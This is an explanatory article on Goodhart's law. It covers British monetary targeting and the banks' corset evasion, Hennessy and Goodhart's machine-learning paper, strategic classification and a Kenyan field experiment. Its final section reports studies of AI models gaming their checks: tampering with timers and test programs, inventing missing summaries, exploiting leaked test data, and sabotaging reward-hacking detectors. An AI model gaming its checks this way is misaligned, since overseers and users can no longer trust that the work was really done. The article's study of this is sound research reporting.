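# Charles Goodhart, Goodhart's Law and Its Application to Machine Learning

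## Who is Charles Goodhart, and what did he mean by his law?

Charles Goodhart (born 1936) is a British monetary economist who spent seventeen years at the Bank of England. People outside economics know him mostly for Goodhart's law, which comes from a sentence he wrote in 1975 saying that statistical relationships tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. He was commenting on money and inflation, but AI researchers now apply the law to systems that score well on a measure without doing what their designers wanted.

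Parents want their children to learn at school, but learning is hard to measure, so they judge the school by its exam results. Learning is the *goal*, the thing people want, and exam results are the *proxy*, the measurable quantity they use in its place. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a person, an institution or an algorithm pushes to improve the proxy. When there is little pressure, exam results rise and fall with learning, because children who learn more also do better in exams. But if the head teacher's job depends on the results, teachers may start drilling past papers, and results can then rise without anybody learning more.

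Goodhart studied economics at Cambridge, took a doctorate at Harvard, and joined the Bank of England in 1968, expecting a two-year secondment. He stayed until 1985 because, as he recalled in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), almost nobody else there was following the latest monetary theory. He then returned to the London School of Economics, where he had taught in the 1960s, and was a professor there until 2002. From 1997 to 2000 he also sat on the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates. His latest book, *The Unanchored Central Banker* (2026), written with Manoj Pradhan, is about how strained public finances will limit what central banks can do.

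In the Financial Times article *Charles Goodhart* (May 2026), an interviewer asked Goodhart whether AI could hold prices down, as the entry of China and eastern Europe into world trade once did. He answered that nobody knows, "and certainly I don't". He added that technological breakthroughs have tended to take effect slowly, and that AI is inflationary for now because of the spending on data centres and energy. He was discussing AI as an economic shock, and came closest to the AI uses of his law in a 2023 paper on machine learning, written with Christopher Hennessy.

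### Money as a proxy

The goal in the 1970s was low inflation, and the proxy was a monetary aggregate, an official total of the money in the economy. Britain had several of these. The narrow measure, M1, counted cash plus bank deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. M3 added savings deposits and deposits in foreign currency. Sterling M3 (£M3) was M3 without the foreign currency deposits.

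The link from money to inflation depended on velocity, which is national income in cash terms divided by the stock of money. By definition, money growth plus velocity growth roughly equals income growth. A government can use this relation to set policy only if it can predict velocity. For example, if it wants cash incomes to rise by 10% and expects velocity to rise by 2%, it should aim for money growth of about 8%. To predict velocity, economists estimated "demand-for-money" equations, which describe how the amount of money people choose to hold depends on their incomes and on interest rates.

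Goodhart helped supply the British equations. In 1970 he and Andrew Crockett reported a fairly stable relationship for both narrow and broad money. Their colleague Lionel Price judged such equations accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy. Hacche re-examined that judgment in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, after policy based on the equations had gone badly. In 1971 the government scrapped its ceilings on bank lending, which had existed in some form since 1939, and relied on interest rates instead. According to Duncan Needham's *The 1981 Budget*, in March 1972 officials adopted an unpublished target of 20% growth in M3, a figure they took straight from the Bank's equations. M3 grew by 27% that financial year, and had grown by 72% by the time the government gave up on the policy in December 1973.

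Goodhart argues that the reform changed how banks behaved. Free of the ceilings, they competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates. At times the rates were so good that a well-placed company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. Each round trip added to M3, though nobody bought anything with the money. The equations were based on years when banks could not compete like this. Needham puts more weight on politics, specifically Prime Minister Edward Heath's refusal to let interest rates rise far enough. Both can be true, since Heath's refusal explains why the money supply grew out of control, but only Goodhart's account explains why the equations failed.

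The collapse was also limited to the equation, which was no longer precise enough to set policy by. High inflation did follow the surge in M3, and most British monetarists (economists who held that money growth drives inflation) took this as proof that broad money was the right thing to watch.

### The 1975 remark

Goodhart based his law on a pattern he had noticed in most developed countries. Between 1972 and 1974, their demand-for-money equations went wrong, and the worst failure was nearly always in the monetary aggregate that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for M3 broke down while the one for M1 held up.

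He put this into a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". In the abstract of its 1984 reprint, he calls Britain's experience since 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies it in a bibliography as the first paper to refer to the law. He wrote that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" with the aim of control. In the 1997 memoir he remembered it a little differently, saying that the regularity collapses, not that it tends to, when governments rely on it. Another writer wrote the popular version, about a measure that becomes a target.

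Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, which reached a second edition in 2025, describes his original statement of the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying he is "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles.

Goodhart was contrasting his law with a deeper analysis, the Lucas critique. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart regards this as the core of his own law, but adds that authorities that have set a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points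 out that Lucas gave economists a practical remedy, which was to build people's likely reactions into the model, whereas Goodhart gave only a warning.

Steele's illustration shows another way the law can work. Suppose that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The policy fails without anyone gaming the measure, because the rings never caused the births.

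Chance could explain part of the pattern that Goodhart saw. He writes that central banks tended to choose the monetary aggregate whose past link with incomes looked the most stable. If some of that stability was luck, that link would be expected to weaken more than the others, even if nobody had acted on it. So in 1975 there were already several possible explanations for why a regularity broke down, and Goodhart's observation was not enough to distinguish between them.

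### Britain's targets, 1976–87

The Labour government began publishing targets in 1976, during a sterling crisis, and Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government made them central to its economic policy in 1980. *The Evolution of British Monetarism* (Davies, 2012) describes the Conservative plan to lower the range for £M3 growth from 7–11% in 1980–81 to 4–8% in 1983–84. Goodhart thought this reckless. When two economists proposed something similar in October 1979, he drafted a letter calling this way of picking numbers "breath-taking in its irresponsibility", though Needham reports that he never sent it.

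Targets and results for £M3 appear side by side below. The growth figures up to 1979 come from Needham, and the later ones from Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. The later target ranges come from Davies, from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1987), and from Hotson's *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010), which is part memoir and part history. Hotson was an economist who worked under Goodhart at the Bank.

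| Financial year | Target range | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977–78 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978–79 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 17.9% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 14.7% |
| 1982–83 | 8–12% | 11.8% |
| 1983–84 | 7–11% | 8.0% |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | 18.8% |

The targets and growth figures do not cover exactly the same periods. The 1980–81 target ran for fourteen months from February 1980, while the growth figure covers twelve. The table also uses the ranges for 1982–83 and 1983–84 that the government raised in 1982. Under the 1980 plan they would have been 5–9% and 4–8%, and growth in 1982–83 would have missed its target. The minister told Parliament that "M3" grew by 19% in 1986–87, which is evidently the same growth, rounded. The table omits 1984–85, when £M3 grew by 11.5%, and 1985–86, when it grew by 16.7%. The government suspended the target in October 1985 and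 set none for broad money from 1987.

Goodhart's law is about a relationship failing, so missing a target is not in itself an example of it. The test is whether £M3 was still a useful guide to incomes and prices, and in the early 1980s it was not. Inflation was 9.8% in March 1979, peaked at 21.9% in May 1980 and fell to 12.6% by March 1981, after a year in which £M3 grew far faster than planned. Some of this rise and fall had nothing to do with money. The government raised value added tax from 8% to 15% in June 1979, and the effect dropped out of the annual inflation rate after twelve months. Inflation can also lag behind money by a couple of years, as people believed it had in the 1970s, and Goodhart recalls that the Bank waited anxiously for the excess money to feed through into spending, but it never did. Velocity had been rising but began to fall in 1979, and high interest rates and a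 very strong pound brought inflation down at about the pace the government had wanted.

The Bank's governor, Gordon Richardson, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer, which must be broken if it reads warm when there is frost on the trees. In July 1980 the government cut interest rates even though its chosen measure implied that it should raise them.

### What broke the thermometer?

The closest thing to gaming in this history involves the "corset", a control on bank deposits that the Bank introduced in December 1973. It penalised any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. The Bank used it to act directly on the proxy, M3. A Bank official wrote that its purpose was "quite simply, to contain the growth of M3", without higher interest rates.

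Banks found ways round the corset. Suppose a company wants to borrow £1 million and its bank is close to the limit. Instead of making a loan, the bank guarantees a bill (a short-term IOU), and the company sells the bill to an investor who would otherwise have kept the money on deposit. The company gets its £1 million, and the investor gets something almost as safe and convenient as a deposit. £M3 is lower than it would have been with an ordinary loan, though the company can spend just as much. Officials called this the bill leak. Banks could also lend through branches abroad, but exchange controls (legal limits on moving money out of the country) kept that channel small until October 1979. Goodhart thinks the corset worked rather well the first time. When the government brought it back in 1976, the banks were better prepared.

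After the government abolished exchange controls, any bank could avoid the corset by using a foreign branch, such as one in Paris, so the corset had to be abolished too. It ended in June 1980, and hidden business came back onto the banks' books. Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2% in the month, but it rose by nearly 5%. The rebound is good evidence that pressure on the proxy had corrupted it, and the larger the rebound, the less reliable the earlier figures had been.

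The returning money doesn't account for the whole overshoot. Needham cites official estimates that exclude it, in which £M3 was still growing at an annual rate of 16%, and 17% a month later, against a ceiling of 11%. The end of exchange controls is not really a separate explanation, since it mattered mainly by making the corset useless. Something else was driving bank lending, possibly the policy itself. Hotson reports research at the Bank suggesting that, in the short run, higher interest rates did little to discourage borrowing and might even increase firms' need to borrow.

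Deregulation looks like the stronger explanation for the later years. By 1986–87 the corset had been gone for six years and could hardly explain growth of 18.8%. Hotson attributes that overshoot to the banks' expansion into mortgages, until then the business of building societies (savings institutions whose deposits £M3 left out). To the extent that banks were just taking over this business, £M3 would have grown without a matching increase in total credit, with or without a target.

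The years in which £M3 stayed within its range are not clear evidence of monetary control. The government could lower £M3 by selling more bonds to the public than it needed to cover its deficit, because buyers paid for them from their bank deposits. Hotson says the authorities relied on this "overfunding" in 1982–83 rather than using interest rates to restrain lending. In 1985 the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, ended the practice, and £M3 soon overshot its range again. The authorities had been managing their own measure, much as Goodhart's encyclopedia entry describes.

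A more basic reason to doubt that these years test the law is that the relationship between money and incomes may have collapsed before the targets of the 1980s could break it. Goodhart wrote in an internal note in January 1977 that the relationship, always weaker in Britain than in America, had "recently largely collapsed". Hotson also stresses that Britain had no usable equation for M3 or £M3 when it began to publish targets in 1976. The targets were meant to restrain government borrowing and reassure the financial markets.

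M1 is a rough comparison because it was not the headline target. Its equation held up through the 1970s, while the M3 equation failed, which fits Goodhart's law. But the M1 equation also broke down in the early 1980s. Hotson attributes this to structural changes, including the new practice of paying interest on current accounts. A colleague who re-estimated the M1 equations in 1982 concluded that they had become "useless for policy". Deregulation could evidently break a monetary relationship even when targeting played little part.

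The corset is therefore the best British evidence for Goodhart's mechanism, because we can trace money leaving the measure and coming back. £M3 as a whole also stopped being a guide to incomes and inflation, but we can't tell how much of that was due to targeting. The Thatcher government abolished exchange controls, removed the corset and launched its four-year targets all within nine months, so we can't separate their effects.

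## What does Goodhart's own paper on machine learning show?

Nearly fifty years after the Sydney conference, Goodhart wrote a short paper about his law with Christopher Hennessy of London Business School. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that if a lender knows exactly what it costs people to game a prediction model, the lender can completely undo the effect of the gaming. Like Lucas's remedy, theirs builds people's reactions into the model. But it works completely because the paper assumes that everyone faces the same costs. Other work, including a field experiment in Kenya, suggests that differences between people matter a great deal.

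Suppose a bank wants to predict how much of a loan each applicant will repay. It has records of past borrowers, including *covariates* such as income or savings, which are the inputs a statistical model uses to predict an outcome. These borrowers had no reason to distort their data, because nobody was scoring them. The bank fits a linear model to their records. The model starts from a constant, the intercept, and adds each covariate multiplied by a number, its slope. The bank then publishes the model and uses it on new applicants.

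Repayment is the goal, and predicted repayment is the proxy. New applicants all want a high prediction, and they can pay to change their covariates. For example, somebody might borrow from a relative for a week to make their savings look larger. Hennessy and Goodhart call this *manipulation*. It raises the prediction without changing repayment.

### How large is the bias?

The simplest way to fit a linear model is to choose the slopes that minimise the squared prediction errors in the past data. With many covariates and few borrowers, this method tends to pick up chance patterns. Ridge and Lasso regression limit this problem by penalising large slopes. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared slopes, while Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values and often sets some slopes to exactly zero, which drops those covariates from the model.

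Now suppose that changing a covariate by an amount *a* costs an applicant *ca*²/2, where *c* measures how hard manipulation is. If the covariate has slope *b*, the change raises the prediction by *ba*. The applicant keeps going until the cost of a little more manipulation, *ca*, equals the gain from it, *b*. So the applicant manipulates by *b/c*, which raises the prediction by *b*²/*c*. Adding this up over all the covariates gives the *Goodhart bias*, the prediction error that manipulation adds when the bank applies its original model unchanged:

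Goodhart bias = (sum of squared slopes) / *c*

The applicant's total cost is half the bias. For example, with slopes of 3 and 1 and *c* = 5, each applicant changes the two covariates by 0.6 and 0.2. The bias is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, and each applicant's total cost is 1.

Ridge happens to shrink the same sum that determines the bias, so a stronger Ridge penalty also reduces the bias. Lasso has a similar connection, but only in an extreme case where small changes are very easy and changes beyond a certain size are prohibitively difficult. Everyone then changes every covariate by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the bias is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 4 in the example. Either penalty could remove the bias only by shrinking every slope to zero, and the model would then predict nothing.

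### Removing the bias

A much easier fix is for the bank to lower the intercept by 2 and leave the slopes alone. In the example, all applicants manipulate by the same amounts, whatever their true income or savings, so every prediction is too high by 2. Applicants will still manipulate after the change, because the slopes still reward it, but the predictions will be the same as if everyone had been honest.

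This doesn't work if the cost depends on the percentage change. Hennessy and Goodhart give financial statements as a likely case, because adding £10,000 to reported profits is presumably easier for a company that earns £1 million than for one that earns £20,000. With the cost function they use, a company with a true covariate of *x* manipulates by *bx/c*, so larger companies add more. The covariate's contribution to the prediction is then (*b* + *b*²/*c*)*x*, and the bank has to choose *b* so that *b* + *b*²/*c* equals the slope it found in the honest data. If *c* = 1 and that slope is 2, the new slope is 1. Every company doubles its covariate, so the new slope gives the same prediction as a slope of 2 on the true figure.

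Sometimes no such slope exists, as Hennessy and Goodhart acknowledge. For instance, if *c* = 1 and the honest slope is −1, the bank needs *b* + *b*² to equal −1, but this expression never falls below −1/4. So the correction can fail for covariates that count strongly against an applicant.

They also propose a general algorithm for other kinds of cost. For each candidate model, the bank changes the past borrowers' covariates as those borrowers would have if they had faced that model. It then measures how well the candidate predicts repayment from the altered data, and picks the best one, taking into account any penalty on the slopes.

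Hennessy and Goodhart argue that this algorithm reproduces both of their corrections, but for percentage costs it does so only when the penalty is zero. Their correction penalises the slopes on the honest data and then adjusts them, whereas the algorithm penalises slopes that are already adjusted. If a single covariate has an honest slope of 4, *c* = 1, and the Ridge penalty is strong enough to halve that slope to 2, the correction then reduces it to 1. With the same penalty, the algorithm gives a slope of about 1.47. Both remove the Goodhart bias, but the algorithm shrinks the slope much less than the bank intended, so the bank would have to choose its penalty again.

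A bank might not notice the problem. Statisticians usually check a model by cross-validation, which means fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart warn that this cannot detect Goodhart bias, because both parts of the data come from people who had never seen the model, and the manipulation starts only after the bank publishes it.

A model's error can rise enormously once people respond to it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulated a case designed to make manipulation a serious problem. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on unmanipulated data and about 4,198 once people responded to it. A model that allowed for manipulation had errors of 7.27 and 6.86. Anyone comparing the two on unmanipulated data would have chosen the ordinary regression, even though it did far worse once people responded.

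### Who pays for the manipulation?

Once the bank has lowered the intercept by 2, the applicants who each spend 1 on manipulation get only the prediction they would have got if nobody manipulated. But an applicant who refuses to manipulate saves 1 and gets a prediction that is 2 too low, so everybody manipulates even though nobody gains.

The bank has little reason to mind the gaming, since its predictions are accurate. Hennessy and Goodhart show that it therefore penalises large slopes less than would be best for society. Raising the penalty slightly above the level that is best for accuracy would barely affect the predictions, but it would lower the slopes and so reduce what people spend on gaming. A planner who cared about both accuracy and that spending would choose the stronger penalty.

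Averaging models also helps. Suppose one model has slopes of 3 and 1 and another has slopes of 1 and 3. With *c* = 5, each applicant spends 1 under either model. Averaging the two gives slopes of 2 and 2, and each applicant then spends 0.8. Spending falls the most, by half, when the two models use entirely different covariates. This can easily happen with Lasso, because it drops covariates.

Computer scientists had already studied a similar game for yes-or-no decisions. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" then decides how to change their features in response. The Contestant gains from a change only if it gets them accepted. The best rule is also much harder to find. The problem is computationally intractable in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*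 (2026) reiterates, although Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method under some assumptions about how hard features are to change.

A natural defence is to raise the threshold for acceptance. Milli, Miller and colleagues prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this benefits the institution at the expense of the people it classifies. Someone who would have passed honestly may now have to spend money or effort to pass. Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants are in much the same position after the bank lowers the intercept.

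### What if some people are better at gaming?

Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the bank knows the cost of manipulation and that this cost is the same for every applicant. According to *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), most work on strategic classification likewise assumes that the designer knows exactly how people will respond.

If the bank knows this, it can work back from each reported covariate to the true one, so manipulation destroys no information. The relationship between the true covariates and repayment never changes, so the bank can restore its predictions with simple arithmetic. This is much milder than the collapse Goodhart described in 1975. Britain's corset was a harder case because the Bank of England could only estimate how much lending the banks had moved out of sight, so it didn't know how much money to add back to £M3.

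Suppose two applicants have true savings of 10 and 12. The first is good at gaming and the second is bad at it, so both report 12. They look identical to the bank, which can't separate them by changing the intercept or slope.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this problem and find that the designer should use a flatter rule, one that puts less weight on the data than seems justified. In their illustration, unmanipulated data give a slope of 1. A designer who keeps re-estimating the slope as people respond might settle at 0.7, because people who face a slope of 0.7 produce data that also give 0.7. But the best slope might be 0.6. Moving slightly below 0.7 loses almost no accuracy, since 0.7 was already the best fit to its own data, and it makes the data more informative by weakening the incentive to game.

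Sticking to it is difficult because people who face a slope of 0.6 produce data that suggest a slope of, say, 0.75, so the designer will always be tempted to raise the slope. Competition makes this worse, since a bank that deliberately underuses its data will lose out to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that governments might have to intervene.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the broader idea of *performative prediction*, which covers any situation where a prediction changes the data it is about. In their terms, a model is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, like the slope of 0.7. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest error once people have responded, like the slope of 0.6. Repeated retraining can lead to a stable model, but doesn't always. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the retrained regression's error was still swinging between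 about 1,100 and 8,400 after a thousand rounds.

A flatter rule isn't always best, though. In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennessy study borrowers who manipulate their credit scores to get lower interest rates. In one version, each borrower either stays honest or inflates a covariate by a fixed amount. If the covariate is a strong enough predictor, the lender can do best with a steeper slope, which leads every borrower to inflate. All the scores are then too high by the same amount, and a lower intercept corrects them. Differences in manipulation between borrowers make predictions worse, but manipulation need not do so if everyone inflates equally.

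Gamba and Hennessy also qualify the claim that statistical relationships break down under pressure. If a covariate never predicted repayment, it still won't in later estimates, however much people manipulate it. If it did predict repayment, and the lender uses the original model unchanged, the intercept, the slope or both will be lower when the lender re-estimates them. The slope can rise while the intercept falls. Borrowers with weak scores have the most to gain from a better one, so they manipulate more, and the reported figures are closer together than the true ones. A given difference in the reported figures then represents a larger difference in risk.

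### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

In some weeks the participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which gave the researchers data on how they normally behaved. In others the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This let the researchers measure how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. Sending extra texts was much easier than making extra calls.

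In the final phase, participants got offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned either an ordinary Lasso model or a "strategy-robust" one, which they had fitted to predict well after people manipulated their behaviour. They also randomised whether participants could see the formula. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over income and the other characteristics that the app tried to predict.

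| Model | Honest data | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Lasso looked slightly better on the honest data, as Hennessy and Goodhart's warning about cross-validation would suggest. But when participants could see the formula, the robust model's error was 11% lower than Lasso's. Publishing the Lasso formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust model and publishing it raised the error by only 9.3%.

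I'd expect a real lender to care about the size of these effects, and here the evidence is weaker.

The researchers' model had predicted that publishing the Lasso formula would raise its error to $7.78, but people gamed it far less than expected. The robust model's 5% advantage for income alone could easily have been due to chance. The phone data were also poor predictors to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income.

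Measuring the costs of manipulation is another obstacle, since few lenders could run an experiment like this one. Björkegren and colleagues tried asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the incentives, but the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Lenders may not need to follow each person for weeks, though. In an online appendix from August 2026, they re-estimated the costs using one randomly chosen incentivised week per person. The results, averaged over many random draws, were almost identical to the original estimates.

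The robust model changed the slopes, whereas Hennessy and Goodhart's correction would change only the intercept if manipulation were equally hard for everyone. To predict income, the robust model cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, dropped incoming texts, and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls. It did this because people differed in gaming ability. Those at the 90th percentile found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th. When the researchers left the unexplained part of these differences out of their model, it predicted a published formula's performance no better than assuming that nobody would manipulate anything.

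## How did a remark about money become a law about AI?

Goodhart's remark reached AI through schools and universities. In a 1996 book chapter on accountability, Keith Hoskin gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, then gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the auditing of British universities, and one of her examples was that an upper-second degree becomes a poorer guide to how students differ once it is the normal expectation.

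The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) called Strathern's version more succinct and more general. Goodhart had written that a statistical regularity tends to collapse, and a regularity needs two quantities, such as money and incomes, and a record of how they moved together. The popular wording drops the second quantity, the record and the "tends", so it covers any measure used as a target, even if nobody ever checked how closely the measure followed the goal.

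AI researchers usually quote this wording. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that in deep learning a measure is by definition the target, because training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the cost. Goodhart's own wording is harder to apply here, since designers often write the measure themselves and have no past relationship to rely on. But the popular version isn't literally true, because a model trained to make fewer errors on one set of photographs usually gets better at recognising new ones, as it must for machine learning to be useful.

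The American social psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point before Goodhart. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell deserves priority, and the dates support this. But Campbell cited a 1956 essay on the harm performance measures do, so neither man was the first to notice the problem.

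Goodhart's remark has no equivalent of the second part of Campbell's law. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. This made both the clearance rate and the justice system less reliable. In another case, in Texarkana, private contractors who earned more if their pupils' test scores rose taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors argued that they had met the agreed goal of improving scores on that test.

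### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant developed the idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A basketball coach who wants good players (the goal) and picks them by height (the proxy) could run into all four.

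The *regressional* variant arises because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. A randomly chosen seven-foot man in his twenties is probably good at basketball, but not good enough to play professionally, because ability depends on much more than height. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, people who score 10 points above average on the proxy will be, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact proxy. It is fairly harmless, because a coach still does better by picking tall players than by picking at random.

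In the *extremal* variant, the relationship fails outside the range in which people observed it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the original estimate is wrong, as when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for.

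In the *causal* variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A coach could make the whole team taller by giving them high-heeled shoes. Steele's example of the government that restricts wedding rings to reduce births also fits this variant. Unlike in the first two variants, the coach is changing people's height instead of choosing among people who differ in height.

In the *adversarial* variant, somebody else exploits the proxy for their own ends. Many college players have exaggerated their height because scouts prefer tall players. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

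Some of the British history fits this scheme well. Banks that avoided the corset through the bill leak were adversaries in this sense. Overfunding was causal, because the government lowered £M3 by selling bonds without restraining bank lending. If central banks picked a monetary aggregate whose good past record was partly luck, that was a regressional error, though they were selecting the proxy itself rather than using it to select something else.

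The collapse that prompted Goodhart's remark fits these categories less well. The demand-for-money equations failed under conditions that economists had not observed when they estimated the equations, which sounds extremal. But the 1971 reform created those conditions, not pressure on M3. The companies that borrowed from one bank to deposit at another were not adversaries either, because they wanted a profit and had no reason to care about M3. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions of these laws, which they attribute to a lack of formal definitions.

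Gaming a credit score is adversarial, but it is also causal, because an applicant who borrows savings for a week raises the proxy without becoming more likely to repay. Manheim and Garrabrant accept such overlaps, and describe the ordinary cobra effect as an agent's use of causal manipulation. In their scheme, a teacher who alters grades is an example of the causal variant if the teacher is using the grades to improve learning, and of the adversarial variant if somebody else is. One can also infer little about the damage from the category. Both of Hennessy and Goodhart's cases are adversarial, but their lender can fully correct its predictions only when every applicant finds gaming equally hard, not when some are better at it than others.

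*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a rival classification. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about cause and effect. The belief can be wrong about what causes what, the shape of the relationship, or how much chance is involved. It may have been wrong from the start, gone out of date, or become wrong because someone acted on it. Britain's old equations went out of date after 1971, so they fit the second case. The scheme's weakness is that it covers nearly any error. For example, it includes the belief, before Kepler, that planets move in circles, although nobody was using that belief as a target.

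### Reward hacking

AI researchers mostly use Goodhart's law to explain *reward hacking*. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting it, describes models that achieve "high measured reward without completing the intended task". *Specification gaming*, meeting the letter of an objective but not its intent, is nearly the same thing. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for cases that arise during training. Thomas and Uminsky mention an early example from a reimplementation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The reimplementation was meant to play well, but if the rules allowed passing, it learned to pass forever.

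Recent cases mostly involve language models that write and run code. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%) on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. In some tasks, o3 had to make a program run faster, so the proxy was the measured running time, and o3 sometimes tampered with the timer. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

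In a November 2025 paper from Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what happens when training rewards such tricks. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks would work. Passing the tests was the proxy for writing working code. The model learned to cheat, for instance by making the test program exit early and report success. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

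This resembles the second part of Campbell's law more than anything Goodhart wrote, because the training damaged the model's wider behaviour as well as the measure. That wider damage depended on how the researchers presented the task. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings that go beyond programming. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The goal is honest summaries, but the proxy only checks that every answer exists and has the right format, so a model that invents the missing summary passes. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested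 gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

A newer Claude model had the highest hacking rate in a different test. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven AI agents to build prediction models and improve their scores on a public test. The goal was to predict new data accurately, which the researchers checked with a hidden test. In one task, each data point came from a source, such as a user or a device, with its own quirk that a model could not predict for a new source. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their quirks. This raised the public score but didn't help on the hidden test, where all the sources were new. The overall hacking rate was 57.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.1%, while Kimi K2.5 had the lowest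 rate, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is misleading, because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs.

In half of the runs, the agents were told to improve the score, with no mention of shortcuts, so an agent that used one had much the same defence as the Texarkana contractors. The other half are better evidence because the instructions warned against this kind of shortcut, and the rate of shortcut use was still 54.0%.

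The table compares hacking rates with and without such a warning. The figures for impossible tasks come from *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. In the coding version, passing the tests is again the proxy, and the goal is working code or an honest report that the problem has no solution.

| Model | Test | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
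| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BAITBENCH | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | BAITBENCH | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | BAITBENCH | 51.1% | 59.4% |

Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 24.0% to 78.9% of the time, depending on the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, advises against pooling such rates because they depend on the task and the software around the model.

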